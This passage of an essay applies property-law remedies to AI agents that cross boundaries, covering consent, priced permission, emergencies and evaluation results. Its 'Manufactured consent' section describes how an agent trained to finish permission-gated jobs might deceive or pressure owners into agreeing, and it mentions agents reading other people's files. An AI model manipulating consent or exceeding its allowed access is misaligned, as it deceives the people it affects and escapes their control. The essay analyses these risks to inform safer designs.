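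All the models were nearly perfect when the right answer was to obey the rule. When the right answer was to break it, models instructed to follow simple rules did badly. Models instructed to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect in both kinds of case but used the most computing. Letting the models choose between the two methods saved some of that computing while keeping accuracy fairly high, and helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

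This is a large improvement on 2022, but the scores are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The researchers set the right answers by asking what would benefit everyone, then told the models to simulate bargainers seeking mutual benefit and to ignore prior assumptions about rights. A model could therefore score well by applying the researchers' theory, even if real owners would not have agreed. A harder test would include owners like the Jacques, who refuse a deal that looks good for them.

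The cases were also deliberately clear-cut. In the newer version of Hank's story, he earns either less than $20 for serious damage or more than $1 million for something like sticking plastic forks in a lawn. Most real decisions would fall between these extremes, where misjudging the harm could change the answer.

### When the agent cannot pay

If the agent loses 60 points in training for using the server, the owner receives nothing. A liability rule compensates the owner as well as discouraging the crossing, so a designer who wants both effects has to arrange a real payment to the owner.

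An AI agent that controls only $1,000 is judgment-proof, like a company with few assets, so it would risk doing $500,000 of harm for a small gain. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal as giving agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. A duty to pay compensation would have little effect on an agent that owns nothing.

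Somebody else must therefore pay for the harm. Gabison and Xian observe that the company providing an agent can often prevent accidents more cheaply than its users, who may be unable to detect or repair a defect. But the provider can't foresee every use and may refuse to accept unlimited risk. Contracts could divide the risk between provider and user, or an insurer could take it on. Where nobody will cover a large harm, the agent should not be allowed to risk it in return for payment.

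### Blurred lines and emergencies

A ban needs a boundary that the agent can recognise. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 actions a day, of which 200 would cross a boundary, and it correctly classifies 99 per cent of the crossings and 99 per cent of the harmless actions. It will still make 2 crossings a day and refuse 98 harmless actions. Making it more cautious reduces the crossings but leads it to refuse more harmless actions.

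Banning an AI system from every effect that reaches another person would stop almost all useful work, since even a polite email takes up someone's time. Sifakis separates constraints that must always hold, such as avoiding collisions, from goals that an agent can complete, such as parking. The constraints alone do not produce progress, because a car that never leaves the garage satisfies most of them.

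The law's distinction between trespass and nuisance is useful in setting rules for AI agents. Entering a password-protected system resembles trespass, and an agent can follow a firm rule against it with little judgement. Slowing down a shared network resembles nuisance, where the agent has to consider how much harm the slowdown does and whether its use of the network is ordinary.

Firm rules can also cause harm in emergencies. Suppose a laboratory's freezer is failing at night, its owner is asleep, and an agent could save the samples by opening a locked control panel. The samples would be lost under a ban, and also under a consent rule if nobody answered. A priced permission would let the agent save them, just as the law lets a ship stay at a dock during a storm but makes the ship's owner pay for any damage to the dock.

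An exception for emergencies can do more harm than good, because real emergencies are rare and even an accurate agent will sometimes see one where there is none. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 situations are genuine emergencies. Crossing a boundary always does $150 of harm, and in a genuine emergency it also saves $1,000. An agent that judges 99 per cent of situations correctly will make about 10 justified crossings, for a net gain of $8,500, and about 100 mistaken ones, costing $15,000. The exception therefore loses about $6,500 overall. If the agent were right 99.9 per cent of the time, the exception would gain about $7,000.

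People could also fake emergencies to get past the agent. Asking owners beforehand which crossings they would accept in an emergency is safer, and it is easy when there are few owners. The designer can also limit the exception to reversible steps and require the agent to report them at once.

### Manufactured consent

A consent rule gives the agent a reason to get the owner to agree. Suppose an honest request succeeds 30 per cent of the time and a misleading one 80 per cent. If developers reward the agent for finishing jobs that need permission, and nobody checks the requests, training will favour the misleading one. Gabison and Xian list manipulation and deception among the behaviours that can undermine people's supervision of language-model agents, and an agent could use the same methods on an owner.

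To get an owner's consent without lying, an AI agent could ask late at night, mention only the benefits, or repeat the request until the owner gives in. Owners can also stop paying attention without any pressure. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each of 200 daily requests will lose 100 minutes a day, and will probably start approving them unread.

A designer can reduce these problems by giving the agent the same reward whether the owner agrees or refuses, having a separate program write the request, and allowing the owner to withdraw consent later. Under the first measure, however, the agent has little reason to propose useful deals, because it gains nothing when the owner agrees. Consent based on a material falsehood should not count as consent.

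Who gives consent also matters. In *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Kolt asks whether and how often the agent should seek the user's approval along the way. Frequent approval would protect the user's money, but the user cannot consent for the website's other customers or for a competitor whose files the agent might try to read.

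### Where the legal comparison fails

Rough damages work partly because one court's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. But a developer may run a million copies of the same agent, and each copy repeats the same mistake. At the $60 price in the server example, the loss over a million opportunities would be about $14 million, with no errors in the other direction to reduce it.

Courts can also correct mistakes as cases arrive, and people usually change their behaviour when they see what others have had to pay. Judgments don't deter an agent in this way, so its developer has to notice the problem and change the agent, which may have acted thousands of times by then. Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that act with unprecedented speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret. This weakens the case for priced permission more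 than the case for consent, because under priced permission the harm comes before anyone can object.

Some differences favour stricter respect for boundaries. The litigants in Farnsworth's twenty cases failed to bargain partly because they were bitter, but an agent has no grudge to stop it from making an offer. If owners had agents to answer routine requests, asking each owner might cost a cent instead of $5, and asking all 10,000 router owners might cost $100. Consent would then be practical in many cases where courts have had to award damages instead. A single owner could still block the test by holding out, and some owners' agents might exaggerate to get a better price.

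A developer can also withhold the password, network connection or money that an agent would need to cross a boundary. A judge can't do the same with an injunction, which leaves a factory able to emit dust and relies on the threat of contempt to stop it.
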